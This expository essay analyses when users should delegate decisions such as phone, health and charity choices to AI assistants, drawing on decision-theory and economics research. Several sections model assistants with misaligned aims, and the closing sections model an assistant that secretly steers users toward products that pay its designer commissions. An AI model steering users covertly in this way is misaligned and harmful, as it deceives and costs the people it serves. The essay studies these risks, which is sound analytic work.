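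To work out how long to check an assistant's choice, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute has the same probability of finding a remaining error. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair if caught in time, and 600 minutes to sort out later if missed. If the assistant errs with probability q, the first minute of checking has a probability of about q/5 of finding an error, which would save 590 minutes. That minute is worth spending only if q is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

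Above this threshold, a user who keeps checking for exactly as long as it is worthwhile will stop when the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%, whether the assistant's initial error rate was 10% or 1%. She reaches that point after about twelve minutes with the worse assistant and in less than a minute with the better one. Until an assistant is good enough to need no checking, improving it saves her time but does not reduce the errors that get through. In the phone plan test, d would fall and e, the error rate after checking, would stay the same.

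This result depends on errors being equally easy to find throughout and on the user knowing the error rate. Lijo tested part of the model with an AI reviewer that checked briefs drafted by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but switched between checking almost nothing and almost everything instead of adjusting gradually. The experiment does not show how people would behave.

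Checking can use up most of the time that delegation saves. *GDPval* (2025) compared AI models with human experts on realistic work tasks. OpenAI, which built the test, announced that the models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than the experts. But when an expert had to review the output and redo whatever failed, using GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Lijo calculates from the same figures that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model had never failed.

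### Vetting an assistant once

A user who has just installed an assistant does not know e. Vetting means finding out, by testing the assistant or reading about it. If vetting costs her v and the assistant then makes N decisions of the same kind, each decision has to bear a share of v, so the test becomes

3.5e + d + v/N < min(1.5, c).

Suppose c is 2, so that without an assistant she would guess. She tests the assistant by reading the terms herself and comparing her answer with its pick. On each test she spends 2 on reading and 0.3 on the assistant. She gets the right plan, so she nets 11.5 − 2.3 = 9.2, which is 0.8 less than she would get by guessing. Ten tests therefore leave her 8 worse off. If the assistant's error rate turns out to be 0.1, each later decision leaves her 0.85 better off than guessing, and she recovers the loss after ten such decisions.

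Someone who changes phone plans every two years would need forty years to get through twenty contracts, counting both the tests and the later decisions. A user who also wants help with broadband, energy and insurance could get through twenty much faster, if test results for one kind of contract carry over to the others.

The number of tests a user needs depends on how sure she wants to be. If an assistant passes k tests without a mistake, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/k. Lijo uses this rule to calculate how much evidence would justify not checking at all. To certify an error rate below the 0.85% threshold, a user needs 352 consecutive checks without an error.

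Phone plans require much less testing. With d at 0.3, the assistant beats guessing if its error rate is below 34%, and eight tests in a row without an error would establish that with 95% confidence. But an assistant that errs one time in ten has only a 43% chance of passing all eight, so she would reject a good assistant more often than not. One mistake in ten tests would not meet the 95% standard either, because the true error rate could still be as high as 39%. It would still be sensible to use that assistant for phone plans, because her best estimate of e would be around 0.1, and if the true rate is above 34%, she loses only a little on each contract until she notices.

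Someone deciding whether to delegate a one-off choice, such as a mortgage, needs results from other people's tests of the assistant. A consumer organisation that runs several hundred tests for 100,000 members spends very little per member, and the results are useful to each member if the assistant works the same way for everyone and the members want roughly the same things.

### Higher and lower stakes

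So far the difference between the plans has been fixed. If we now multiply it by the stakes, s, a guess leaves her 1.5s short and each mistake by the assistant loses her 3.5s on average. We keep c at 2, e at 0.1 and d at 0.3.

With these numbers, she should delegate when s is between about 0.26 and 4.9, guess when it is lower, and think when it is higher. At the original stakes, where s is 1, delegating is best. When s is 0.2, guessing leaves her 0.3 short and delegating 0.37, so she should guess. When s is 10, guessing leaves her 15 short, delegating 3.8, and thinking only 2, so she should read the terms herself.

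A more accurate assistant is useful at higher stakes. If e were 0.01, she could delegate for s up to nearly 49. The limit also rises with c, and important decisions are often the hardest. If s is 10 but reading the terms takes an effort of 20, delegating is best again. High stakes count against delegating only when the effort of working out the answer herself would be less than her loss from the assistant's mistakes.

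If she doesn't know how much a mistake would matter, she can work out how bad it would have to be to change her decision. Lijo divides the time a tool saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. For the phone plans, delegating instead of thinking saves 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and adds 0.1 mistakes per decision, so it is worthwhile as long as the loss from a mistake is less than 17. Judging whether a wrong phone contract is worse than that may be much easier for her than putting an exact figure on it.

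Higher stakes also justify more checking. In Lijo's example, a user whose assistant errs 10% of the time should check for 12 minutes if an error takes 600 minutes to sort out. If an error took 6,000 minutes, the user should check for about 24 minutes, only twice as long.

All these comparisons use averages, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. That is reasonable for phone contracts, but a user who could not recover from a bad mortgage should give a rare large loss more weight than it gets in an average.

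### Users with unusual tastes

The phone plan example has only two options, and each is either right or wrong for the user. Many decisions are about an amount, such as how much to save or give to charity, so the assistant's choice can be slightly off or far off. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) gives a condition for delegating these choices.

Suppose a user has to decide how much to donate. The right amount depends partly on how effective the charity is, which she can find out only by studying its accounts and record. In the model by He and colleagues, this unknown is ω. Its average is zero, which represents a charity of ordinary effectiveness, and its variance σ² measures how much charities differ. The right amount also depends on how generous she is compared with the average person, which she knows. This is her type, θ, and its average is also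 zero. Her best donation, relative to what an average person would give to an ordinary charity, is ω + θ, and her loss from giving any other amount is the square of the difference.

She has the same three options as before. If she guesses, she gives θ, the right amount for someone like her when the charity is ordinary. Her loss is ω², which averages σ².

If she investigates, she spends c and gets an estimate of ω whose error has variance τ². With the best use of this estimate, she still has an average loss of σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²). This loss is zero if the estimate is exact and approaches σ² as the estimate becomes worthless.

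If she delegates, the assistant takes ω into account but not θ. It gives ω + b, where b is the gap between its choice and the average person's best choice. Her own best choice differs from the average by θ, so the assistant misses it by b − θ. He and colleagues allow b to vary from one charity to another. If it averages zero over all of them, her expected loss is E[b²] + θ², where E[b²] is the average of b squared. When she judges the assistant correctly, which people often fail to do, she should delegate if

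E[b²] + θ² < min(σ², c + σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²)).

The left side is the assistant's squared bias plus the squared distance of her tastes from the average. Delegating is best when this sum is smaller than the loss from guessing and also smaller than the effort of finding out plus any loss that remains afterwards. The condition has the same structure as the phone plan test, except that He and colleagues assume using the assistant takes no effort. In practice, that effort, d, belongs on the left side too.

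Suppose σ² is 16, E[b²] is 4, and investigating gives an exact answer at a loss of 8. For a user with θ = 1, delegating loses 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 8 for investigating and 16 for guessing, so she should delegate. For a user with θ = 3 and the same assistant and charity, delegating loses 4 + 9 = 13, so she should investigate.

Users with unusual tastes gain least from delegating because, unlike thinking or guessing, it ignores their tastes. A very generous donor still gives generously when she guesses, and she benefits as much as anyone from researching the choice, but if she delegates, the assistant gives what the average person would. He et al. prove that, among users who judge the assistant correctly, those further from the average never gain more from having it available than those closer to the average. The loss from ignoring a user's tastes grows with the square of her distance from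 the average, so doubling that distance quadruples the loss.

If investigating becomes harder, more users should delegate, but only those who would lose less by delegating than by guessing. With c at 20, a user with θ = 3 should delegate, since she would lose 13 by delegating and 16 by guessing. A user with θ = 4 would lose 20 by delegating, so she should guess. The same happens if investigating is easy but unreliable. If τ² is 16, half of the original uncertainty remains after she investigates, so even with c at 8 she does no better than by guessing.

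Unusual users can still do well, however, if the assistant consistently leans their way. If the assistant always gives 2 more than the average person would want, a user with θ = 2 gets exactly what she wants. A user with θ = −2, who is just as unusual, gets 4 too much and loses 16.

An assistant that has information about the user can also adjust to her. He and colleagues suggest reading θ as the part of her tastes and circumstances that the assistant has not adapted to. Someone with unusual tastes that are easy to describe may then gain as much from delegating as anyone else, though describing them adds to d.

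### What algorithms have saved people on health plans

Health insurance in the United States is a good case for measuring these quantities in dollars, because economists can estimate what each available plan would cost a particular person. People also already use AI for this decision. In October 2026, the insurance broker eHealth surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that 48% had used an AI tool to review health plans (Casolo, 2026, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*). Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from older, simpler software, and it concerns advice more than full delegation.

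In *When Less is More*, Abaluck and Gruber (2022) studied about 63,000 Oregon school district employees a year. Fewer than half chose the health plan cheapest for them, although many had only two to four to compare. The average employee could have saved $600 by switching to a cheaper plan. This $600 corresponds to the 1.5 that the phone user loses by guessing, and it is the most an assistant could save the average employee on costs. The true error cost may be lower, because some people willingly pay more for a certain doctor or better customer service.

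*How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial that shows how much of such a loss a recommendation can recover. In late 2016, the trial enrolled 1,185 older Californians who could choose among 22 prescription drug plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme. One group got links to public information. Another got a tool that listed each person's expected spending under every plan and an official quality rating. A third got the same tool with a score for each plan and the three best marked as recommended.

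In the group with public information, 28% switched plans. The recommendations raised this share by 8 percentage points, and people who were offered them cut their expected costs by $94 more than the group with public information. For those who used the tool, the extra saving was $116. The version without scores had about half the effect on costs, and that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. People who switched after seeing recommendations moved to plans that were on average $595 cheaper for them than their old ones, but some would have switched anyway.

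Three quarters of the people with only public information spent more than an hour on their choice, and the tool's recommendations raised that share by 8 points. In the terms of the test, the advice reduced the error cost but increased the decision cost. Bundorf and colleagues point out that people were still more satisfied with the process, and may be willing to spend time on a choice when they can use that time productively.

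A user who accepted the top plan would also have saved most of that hour. But the score combined only expected cost and the quality rating, in the same way for everyone. Bundorf and colleagues warn that such a score pushes people towards one set of "expert" preferences. For someone who cares most about keeping a particular pharmacy, the top plan could be a mistake however accurately the tool estimates her costs. Trial participants were also unusually keen shoppers. Nationally, only about 10% of people switch plans in a year, and those whom the tool would have influenced most were the least likely to sign up.

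Software has saved both money and time when professionals used it. In *Managing Intelligence*, Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2021) studied a large private exchange where about 800 agents help retirees choose Medicare plans. In 2015, before the exchange built an AI tool into the agents' software, the average customer's plan cost $1,260 more than the cheapest suitable one. In 2017, with the tool, choices were $278 better than they would have been if agents had decided as before. Calls, which had averaged 59.4 minutes, became about 20% shorter, saving the customer and the agent roughly twelve minutes each.

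The agents gave as much weight as before to how wide a choice of doctors each plan offered, which the tool left out, so they were not following it blindly. Customers who took a plan that the tool had not recommended were more than twice as likely to switch the next year, which suggests that the recommendations suited people in ways other than price. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, because the whole exchange adopted the tool and the comparison is between years. Gruber and colleagues found no general move towards better plans in the same markets over that period, but all of them own shares in the company that makes the tool.

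The Oregon study includes a case closer to real delegation, though to people instead of software. Until 2012, each school district could offer its employees at most four state-negotiated plans, so local officials made much of the choice for them. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that lifting this limit cost employees about $150 each. A short, well-chosen list of plans also helped more than the best available information would have, partly because people who already have a plan tend to keep it or move to a very similar one, regardless of what they learn.

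The short menus worked because the officials removed bad plans. Abaluck and Gruber had earlier found that removing plans at random does not make people better off. It also helped that employees wanted much the same things, so a plan that was bad for the average employee was bad for most of them. In He and colleagues' terms, θ was small for nearly everyone. And the officials had to study the plans only once for the whole district. With around 260 employees per district, a gain of $150 each comes to about $39,000, enough to justify several weeks of an official's time on a comparison that would not have been worth one employee's time.

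## How closely must an assistant's beliefs and aims match the user's?

An assistant can pick the wrong phone plan because it is mistaken about plan B, or because it is aiming at something other than what the user wants. The error rate e in the phone plan test counts both kinds of mistake. If the user has measured e on phone plans, that is enough for her to decide whether to delegate them, but it won't help her decide whether to hand the same assistant her pension, diary and choice of doctor. For that, she has to know how well its beliefs and aims agree with hers in general.

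### Trusting the assistant's estimates

Suppose first that the assistant has exactly the user's aims, so that only its beliefs can differ from hers. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out when a person should be willing to leave every decision to such an expert. An expert here can be anything that assigns probabilities, so the result also covers software.

Their condition is total trust. Let X be any quantity the user is unsure about, such as what plan B is worth to her. She totally trusts the assistant if learning that its estimate of X is at least t would always bring her own estimate to at least t. In symbols, with Ê for the assistant's estimate and E for hers:

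E[X | Ê(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

A user totally trusts an assistant if learning that its estimate of any quantity is at least t would bring her own estimate to at least t, and learning that it is at most t would bring hers to at most t. Dorst and colleagues prove that a user totally trusts an assistant exactly when, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself.

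A case with two options, X and Y, shows why trust leads to delegation. The assistant takes X when it estimates that X is worth at least as much as Y, and otherwise takes Y. In either case, a user who totally trusts it would agree with its choice if she learned how it ranked the two. She therefore can't expect to do better by settling on X or Y in advance than by delegating.

The reverse also holds. Suppose trust fails for some X, because if the user learned that the assistant's estimate was at least 10, she would expect X to be worth only 9. Now suppose the choice is between X and a sure amount just under 10. The assistant takes X whenever its estimate is 10 or more. She expects X to be worth only 9 in those cases, so she would do better to take the sure amount herself.

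*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible states that also applies to the phone plans. If plan B suits the user, the assistant is 80% sure that it does. If it doesn't, the assistant is 90% sure that it doesn't. The assistant then values plan B at 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 6 = 11.6 when it suits her and at 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.7 when it doesn't. It picks the right plan in both states, and delegating gives her 11.5 on average. She can trust it with any other decision that depends on whether plan B suits her, because its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both states.

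Suppose one number in the example is different, so that the assistant is 90% sure that plan B suits her when it does, but still 60% sure when it doesn't. Its opinion is as informative as before, since anyone who heard the figure could tell whether plan B suits her. But it values plan B at either 12.3 or 10.2, so it always picks plan B, and she averages 9.5 when she could have had 10 from plan A. Total trust fails here because she knows beforehand that the assistant's estimate will be at least 10.2, yet her own estimate remains 9.5. She should use this assistant as an adviser rather than a delegate, because asking for its figure and then choosing for herself would give her 11.5 on average.

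Total trust does not require a user to copy the assistant's opinions. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, a user who learned that the assistant was 80% sure would become completely sure. An older and stricter principle, Reflection, would require her to be 80% sure too. Dorst and colleagues reject Reflection as a general standard because nobody can satisfy it with an expert that might be unsure of its own expertise, as many good experts are.

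Dorst and colleagues also show that a user totally trusts an assistant about a quantity exactly when she expects its estimate to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, not just one. A measure is reasonable if a person who wants a good score does best by reporting her real estimate.

For example, suppose a user gains 3 by signing a contract if it has no hidden fee and loses 7 if it has one. She puts the chance of a fee at 20%, so she expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 by signing. The assistant always recognises a hidden fee, but when there is none, it still puts the chance of one at 40%. Its average squared error is 0.128 and hers is 0.16, so it is more accurate by this common measure. Yet it would never sign, because even when there is no fee, it expects to lose 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1. If she delegated, she would give up the expected gain of 1 from signing.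 A good accuracy score is therefore not enough to show that users should delegate.

### Trust on a single topic

Few experts deserve trust about everything. Dorst and colleagues remark that people defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The definition of total trust can be limited to one topic by letting X range only over quantities that depend on that topic.

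The essay *local trust* gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% chance of rain. You think she is a little overconfident, so if she announced 75%, you would put the chance at only 70%. If you learned only that her figure was at least 75%, you would put the chance at exactly 75%. You should still be glad to let her decide any bet on rain if you would otherwise have to decide without hearing her forecast.

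Suppose a bet is worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 72%, and a forecaster accepts it for you when her figure is 75% or 100%. You would disagree with her in the 75% cases, but it rains in 75% of all the cases in which she accepts, so the bet pays on average. You would do better to hear her forecast and decide for yourself, since you know something about her that she doesn't, but that takes more effort.

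Dorst and colleagues proved that a user who would delegate every decision on a topic must totally trust the assistant on that topic. They conjectured the converse, that a user who totally trusts the assistant on a topic would delegate every decision on it, but this remains unproven.

### When the aims differ

Herrmann and colleagues drop the assumption that the assistant shares the user's aims. She is now uncertain about its profile, meaning its beliefs and its aims together. Let u be her utility and v the assistant's. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision exactly when the following holds for every profile she thinks possible and any two acts a and b:

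if E[u(a) | profile] > E[u(b) | profile], then Ê[v(a)] > Ê[v(b)]

The user and the assistant must agree almost completely. Whenever the user would prefer a to b after learning what the assistant believes and wants, the assistant must also prefer a to b. It also follows that if the assistant thinks one event more likely than another, the user must think it at least as likely as the other once she knows the assistant's beliefs and aims.

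The proof shows how a single disagreement can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the user would prefer a to b if the assistant had a certain profile, but an assistant with that profile prefers b. We can then construct a choice between two options that have the same results unless the assistant has that profile, in which case one gives a and the other gives b. The assistant would choose the option that gives b, leaving the user worse off than if she had chosen for herself.

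For this argument, Herrmann and colleagues assume that for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that matches one of them if the event happens and the other if it does not. They also assume that the assistant is certain of its own beliefs and aims, that it might choose either option when it is indifferent, and that some better result and some worse result are each available for certain. The first assumption matters most in practice, because a user who delegates only her shopping will never face most of the choices that the proof could construct.

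"Every decision" is also a very strict standard. An assistant might agree with the user about everything, except that it values one company's contracts at 0.1 more than they are worth to her. Sooner or later that company's contract will be 0.05 worse for her than a rival's, and the assistant will choose it anyway. The condition then fails, although she never loses more than 0.1 on any decision. If the assistant leaves her 0.85 better off on a typical contract, such losses should hardly matter to her.

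So the theorem shows that she can't have a guarantee covering every decision in advance, not that handing over everything would leave her worse off on average. Without that guarantee, she has to consider which decisions are likely to come up and how much she could lose from a disagreement in each. That is manageable for phone contracts. But if she also hands over her medical treatment and savings, one disagreement there could wipe out the gains from thousands of contracts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew a similar line in a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to give AI more freedom over particular tasks, such as driving a car.

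Herrmann and colleagues argue that a user who delegates only one kind of decision can tolerate much more disagreement. Their example is a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The user thinks rain is 50% likely. The assistant's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, but she considers it so underconfident that 60% would convince her it will rain and 40% would convince her it won't. Whatever x is, she does at least as well by delegating. At a price of 0.5, the assistant bets only when it is going to rain, which gains her 0.25 on average, while betting on her own would gain her nothing. She would still sometimes disagree with the assistant's choice. At a price of 0.9, an assistant that is 60% sure of rain would refuse the bet, but she would want to take it if she knew the assistant's estimate.

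But the assistant in this example has the user's aims, so the example shows only that she can tolerate different beliefs. With the phone plans, she can also tolerate some difference in aims. Suppose the assistant knows whether plan B suits her but values plan B at 3 more than it is worth to her. It then compares plan A's 10 with either 16 or 9, and it picks the right plan every time. Any bias below 4 is harmless in this decision. With a bias of 5, it compares 10 with 18 or 11, always picks plan B, and leaves her with 9.5 on average.

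How much bias she can accept depends on how far apart the options are. If plan B were worth either 10.4 or 9.2, a bias of 1 would make the assistant always choose it, for an average of 9.8. A bias can change a choice only when the options differ by less than the bias, so she never loses more than that amount on one decision. An assistant with a small, steady bias is therefore suited to decisions where the options differ a lot. When the options are close, the bias will often determine the choice, but little is at stake.

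### Accuracy against alignment

Herrmann and colleagues propose judging an assistant on its accuracy, its alignment and its reach. Accuracy is how good its beliefs are, alignment is how closely its aims match the user's, and reach is the range of problems and options open to it. A weakness in one can be made up by a strength in another. They illustrate this with games about boxes, which are simplest to follow as plain expected payoffs. (The payoffs leave out the effort of deciding, which would enter as it does in the phone plan test.)

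A box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. The user can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it if she chooses for herself.

The assistant knows more. Before choosing, it learns one value that is not in the box, which leaves two possibilities. But its aims are off. It values opening at either 4 more or 3 less than opening is worth to the user, and she thinks these equally likely. Here is what she gets in each case if she delegates:

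| In the box | Value ruled out | Average of the two left | User gets, if it adds 4 | User gets, if it subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 1.5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 0 |

The twelve results are equally likely and add up to 23, so delegating is worth 23/12, or about 1.92. Choosing for herself is worth 2, which is slightly more, so she should keep the choice. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that also counts missed gains and avoided losses.

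An assistant with the same information and the user's own aims would open the box only when the average of the two remaining values was positive, which would give her 28/12. The misaligned assistant's extra knowledge is therefore worth 4/12 to her, but its aims lose her 5/12. An assistant that overvalued opening by less than 1, or undervalued it by less than 1.5, would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned one, so she would still get 28/12.

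In this game the assistant either opens the box or does not. Where the choice is an amount, such as a donation, any bias does some harm, and so does not knowing what the bias is. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume, like He and colleagues, that the user loses the square of the distance between the assistant's choice and hers. With full discretion, her expected loss is then

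E[b²] = (average bias)² + (variance of the bias)

An assistant that always gives 1 too much loses her 1. One that is equally likely to give the right amount or 2 too much also gives 1 too much on average, but it loses her 2. Uncertainty about an assistant's aims thus counts against it just as much as a known bias does, point for point. (Bergemann and colleagues show that this changes once the user caps what the assistant may do.)

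### What wider reach can add

An assistant may also have options that the user doesn't. It might be able to join a group tariff closed to individuals, or watch prices every hour and switch at the right moment. Herrmann and colleagues isolate this advantage with a game in which the user and assistant have the same beliefs and aims.

The user is given one of three boxes at random and can open it or leave it shut. Opening them is worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the third shut, which is worth 0, so she averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The assistant is given one of five boxes at random, the same three plus two worth 2.5 and 5. It also leaves the third shut, so it averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9. She should therefore delegate, even though the assistant judges every box exactly as she would.

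The gap of 1.23 leaves room for misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she would still gain if the assistant kept a fee for itself, as long as the fee was smaller than the gap. They add that she should delegate even to an assistant that tries to do her as much harm as possible, if the worst option it can choose is better for her than the best option she can choose herself.

That case is logically sound but hard to imagine outside a game, because wide reach usually includes terrible options as well as good ones. An assistant with access to her bank account can find her a better tariff, but it can also empty the account. Extra reach can leave her worse off even when the assistant is perfectly aligned. If the two further boxes were worth less than nothing, the assistant would leave them shut and average 2/5 = 0.4, less than the 0.67 she gets alone. The average falls because the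 boxes come at random, so worthless ones take the place of good ones. An aligned assistant that could pick its own box would never do worse with more boxes.

The guarantee that comes with total trust applies only when comparing two ways of making the same decision. If delegating changes which decisions arise, a user may be better off without the assistant even if she totally trusts it.

### Do assistants have consistent aims?

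All these results assume that the user and the assistant maximise expected utility. This is doubtful for users because large choices are difficult, and experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether assistants built on language models do so.

When researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, its answers are mostly consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Its main finding, however, was a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models that preferred one option to a second and the second to a third nearly always preferred the first to the third. They did worst at keeping their preference between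 two options the same regardless of which others were on the list.

Models' preferences are less consistent when the questions vary more. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) altered the details of the statements that models had to compare and found their preferences less coherent than earlier studies had suggested. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models moral dilemmas of varying severity, presented in two orders. A single ranking of moral principles could explain 36 of the 60 sets of choices, but no model was consistent across all twelve of its sets.

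Herrmann and colleagues assume a rational and transparent assistant, and accept that this assumption rarely holds, especially for neural networks. They reply that if delegating everything requires near-perfect agreement even with such an assistant, an opaque one can only be harder to trust. This reply successfully defends the theorem about delegating everything, because an assistant that prefers plan A to plan B, plan B to plan C and plan C to plan A must disagree about at least one pair with any user who ranks the three.

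The user does not always need to assume that a utility function lies behind the assistant's choices. To fill in the table for the first box game, she needs to know only how often the assistant would open the box in each case. Inconsistent choices do, however, make her past experience with the assistant less useful. If its choice between plans A and B can change when plan C is added, she can't infer much from a run of good picks between A and B about how it will handle a longer menu.

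### Can the user judge an assistant's aims?

The user must also be able to say how likely the assistant is to have one set of aims or another. In the box game she is given odds of one half, but she isn't given any odds for a real assistant.

Sometimes a user can decide whether to delegate without knowing the odds that the assistant has one bias or another. In the box game, delegating is worth 2 to her if the assistant overvalues opening and 11/6 if it undervalues opening. Neither is more than the 2 she gets by choosing for herself, so she should keep the choice whatever the odds.

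In other cases, a rough idea of the assistant's bias is enough. Suppose an assistant knows whether plan B suits the user, but has either a harmless bias towards plan B or one so strong that it always picks that plan. After subtracting 0.3 for the effort of using the assistant, she gets 11.2 in the first case and 9.2 in the second, compared with 10 from guessing. She should delegate if she thinks the chance of the strong bias is below 60%.

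But her evidence may mislead her, because good results in one kind of decision reveal little about aims. The assistant with a bias of 3 passes every test on the original phone plans, where a bias that small never changes the choice. She would reasonably conclude that it shares her aims, and then be worse off for relying on it when the plans are closer together.

A user cannot count on the designer's good intentions. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, observe that designers typically judge an assistant by how helpful its answers seem during the conversation, since the assistant never sees how the user's decision turned out. Training on that measure can favour surprising or persuasive advice over balanced advice. They construct an example in which such an assistant tells only the truth but a rational user gains nothing from it, though she can at least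 veto any action.

A user who can't determine what an assistant aims at in general can still decide whether to delegate one kind of task at a time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats an assistant's reliability as uneven, high on some tasks and low on others that look similar. A user who knew the assistant's error on each task would delegate exactly those where the error was below a threshold. A user who doesn't know it should use a cautious upper estimate, which means delegating fewer tasks. But because she learns mainly from the tasks she delegates, she may never discover that the assistant could have handled some of those she kept.

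## How does delegation move value from the user to the designer?

Designers of assistants commonly earn money through commissions from the companies whose products the assistants pick. Suppose the designer of a phone plan assistant earns a commission when a user signs up for plan B, but nothing when she takes plan A. The assistant always correctly identifies which plan is better for her, and using it takes her no money or effort. If plan B is worth 13 to her, the assistant picks it, which benefits both her and the designer. If plan B is worth only 6 to her, the assistant still picks it with probability p.

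### How much steering will a rational user accept?

The following calculation is original and does not come from a published model. The user gets 13 half the time. The other half of the time she gets 6 with probability p and plan A's 10 otherwise, so on average she gets

0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × (6p + 10(1 − p)) = 11.5 − 2p.

Guessing gets her 10, and thinking gets her 11.5 − c. Delegating is at least as good as both if 2p is no more than the smaller of 1.5 and c, so she will put up with steering as long as

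p ≤ min(1.5, c)/2.

| c | Highest p she will accept | Share of contracts with the wrong plan | What she gets on average at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% | 11.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 10 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 10 |

The harder it is for the user to decide alone, the more steering she will rationally accept, until c reaches 1.5. Above that, she would guess rather than work out the choice herself, so she accepts no further steering. She knows p, so she is not being deceived, and she delegates because her other options are no better.

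If there is no other assistant, the designer can set p at the limit, and the user loses everything she would have gained from an honest assistant. With c at 2, an honest assistant would raise her average from 10 to 11.5, but the designer's assistant leaves her at 10. The designer also has a reason to want contracts that are hard to read, because raising c from 0.2 to 1.5 would let the assistant steer her seven and a half times as often.

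A veto does not help the user when c is 2. With p at 0.75, plan B suits her with probability 4/7 when the assistant picks it, so the pick is worth 10 to her on average, the same as plan A. She can do better if checking is easy. The designer earns nothing on plan A, so she only needs to check picks of plan B. With c at 1 and p at 0.5, doing this gets her 10.75, compared with 10.5 if she accepts every pick. At this c, she should accept every pick without checking only if p is at most 1/3.

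### Why not charge a fee?

The designer could instead charge an open fee and never steer. If c is 2, the user would pay up to 1.5 per contract. At that fee she would end up with 10, the same as under the most steering she would accept, but she would always get the better plan.

The designer, like the user, usually does better with the fee than with steering. Suppose the commission is 1. An honest designer earns an average of 2 per contract from the fee of 1.5 and the commission on the half of contracts where plan B is better. A designer that charges no fee and steers with p = 0.75 earns only 0.875. Each steered pick loses the user 4 and earns the designer 1, so most of the user's loss does not go to the designer. If the user knows p, steering is more profitable than the fee only when the commission is above 4. A seller might pay that much for a contract that brings in far more than it costs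 to serve.

Hidden steering can be more profitable even with a small commission, because a user accounts for a fee she can see but not for steering she doesn't suspect. If she believes p is zero, she will pay the 1.5 fee, and the designer can pick plan B every time. She ends up with 8, 2 less than she would get by guessing, and the designer earns 2.5. The designer may also find it easier to attract users with a free assistant than to charge them for one whose quality they can't yet judge.

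### Commissions from competing sellers

Often several sellers pay commissions and compete for the adviser's favour. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model two firms with rival products, only one of which suits the customer. An adviser, such as an insurance broker, knows more than she does about which one it is. The adviser earns f₁ from a sale by the first firm and f₂ from a sale by the second, but also cares about the match, whether from conscience, concern for reputation or fear of a fine. Let w be how much more a suitable sale is worth to the adviser than an unsuitable one, before commissions. The adviser recommends the first firm's product if the probability that it suits her is at least

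1/2 − (f₁ − f₂)/(2w).

If w is 10 and the first firm pays 4 more than the second, the threshold falls to 0.3. The adviser may then recommend the first firm's product while almost 70% sure that the second firm's is better.

But if the two firms are equally efficient, they pay the same commission. The threshold then returns to 1/2, and the customer gets unbiased advice even from an adviser who hardly cares about her. Commissions are higher when the adviser cares less, because each firm gets more influence for its money. In this model, firms charge the customer everything she expects the recommended product to be worth, so the firms and the adviser share the gain, and even unbiased advice leaves her no better off than if she had bought nothing.

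The balance also depends on every option paying the designer a commission. Inderst and Ottaviani assume that the adviser would rather sell either product than neither. In the phone plan example, plan A may be the contract the user already has, and nobody pays a commission for keeping it. A designer that earns equal commissions from every phone company would still have a reason to make the user switch, even though it would have no reason to favour one company over another.

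Inderst and Ottaviani also explain why firms pay more when commissions are hidden. If customers can see that a firm has raised its commission, they trust a recommendation of its product less, and the firm has to lower its price. Raising a hidden commission gets the firm more recommendations without forcing it to lower its price.

Disclosure therefore lowers commissions, but it can make the allocation of products worse. A firm with lower production costs earns more per sale, so it pays more to win recommendations, and disclosure reduces its commission the most. Customers then buy from it less often. This is harmful if the adviser cares a lot about suitability, because the firm was already selling too little, but helpful if the adviser cares little, because the firm was selling too much. *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, a Kellogg Insight article about this research, describes disclosure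 as good policy in the second case, where a broker's future reputation does not matter. Many software assistants may be closer to that case than a family doctor is, since a user who gets a mediocre phone plan may never find out.

### Sending shoppers to the wrong place first

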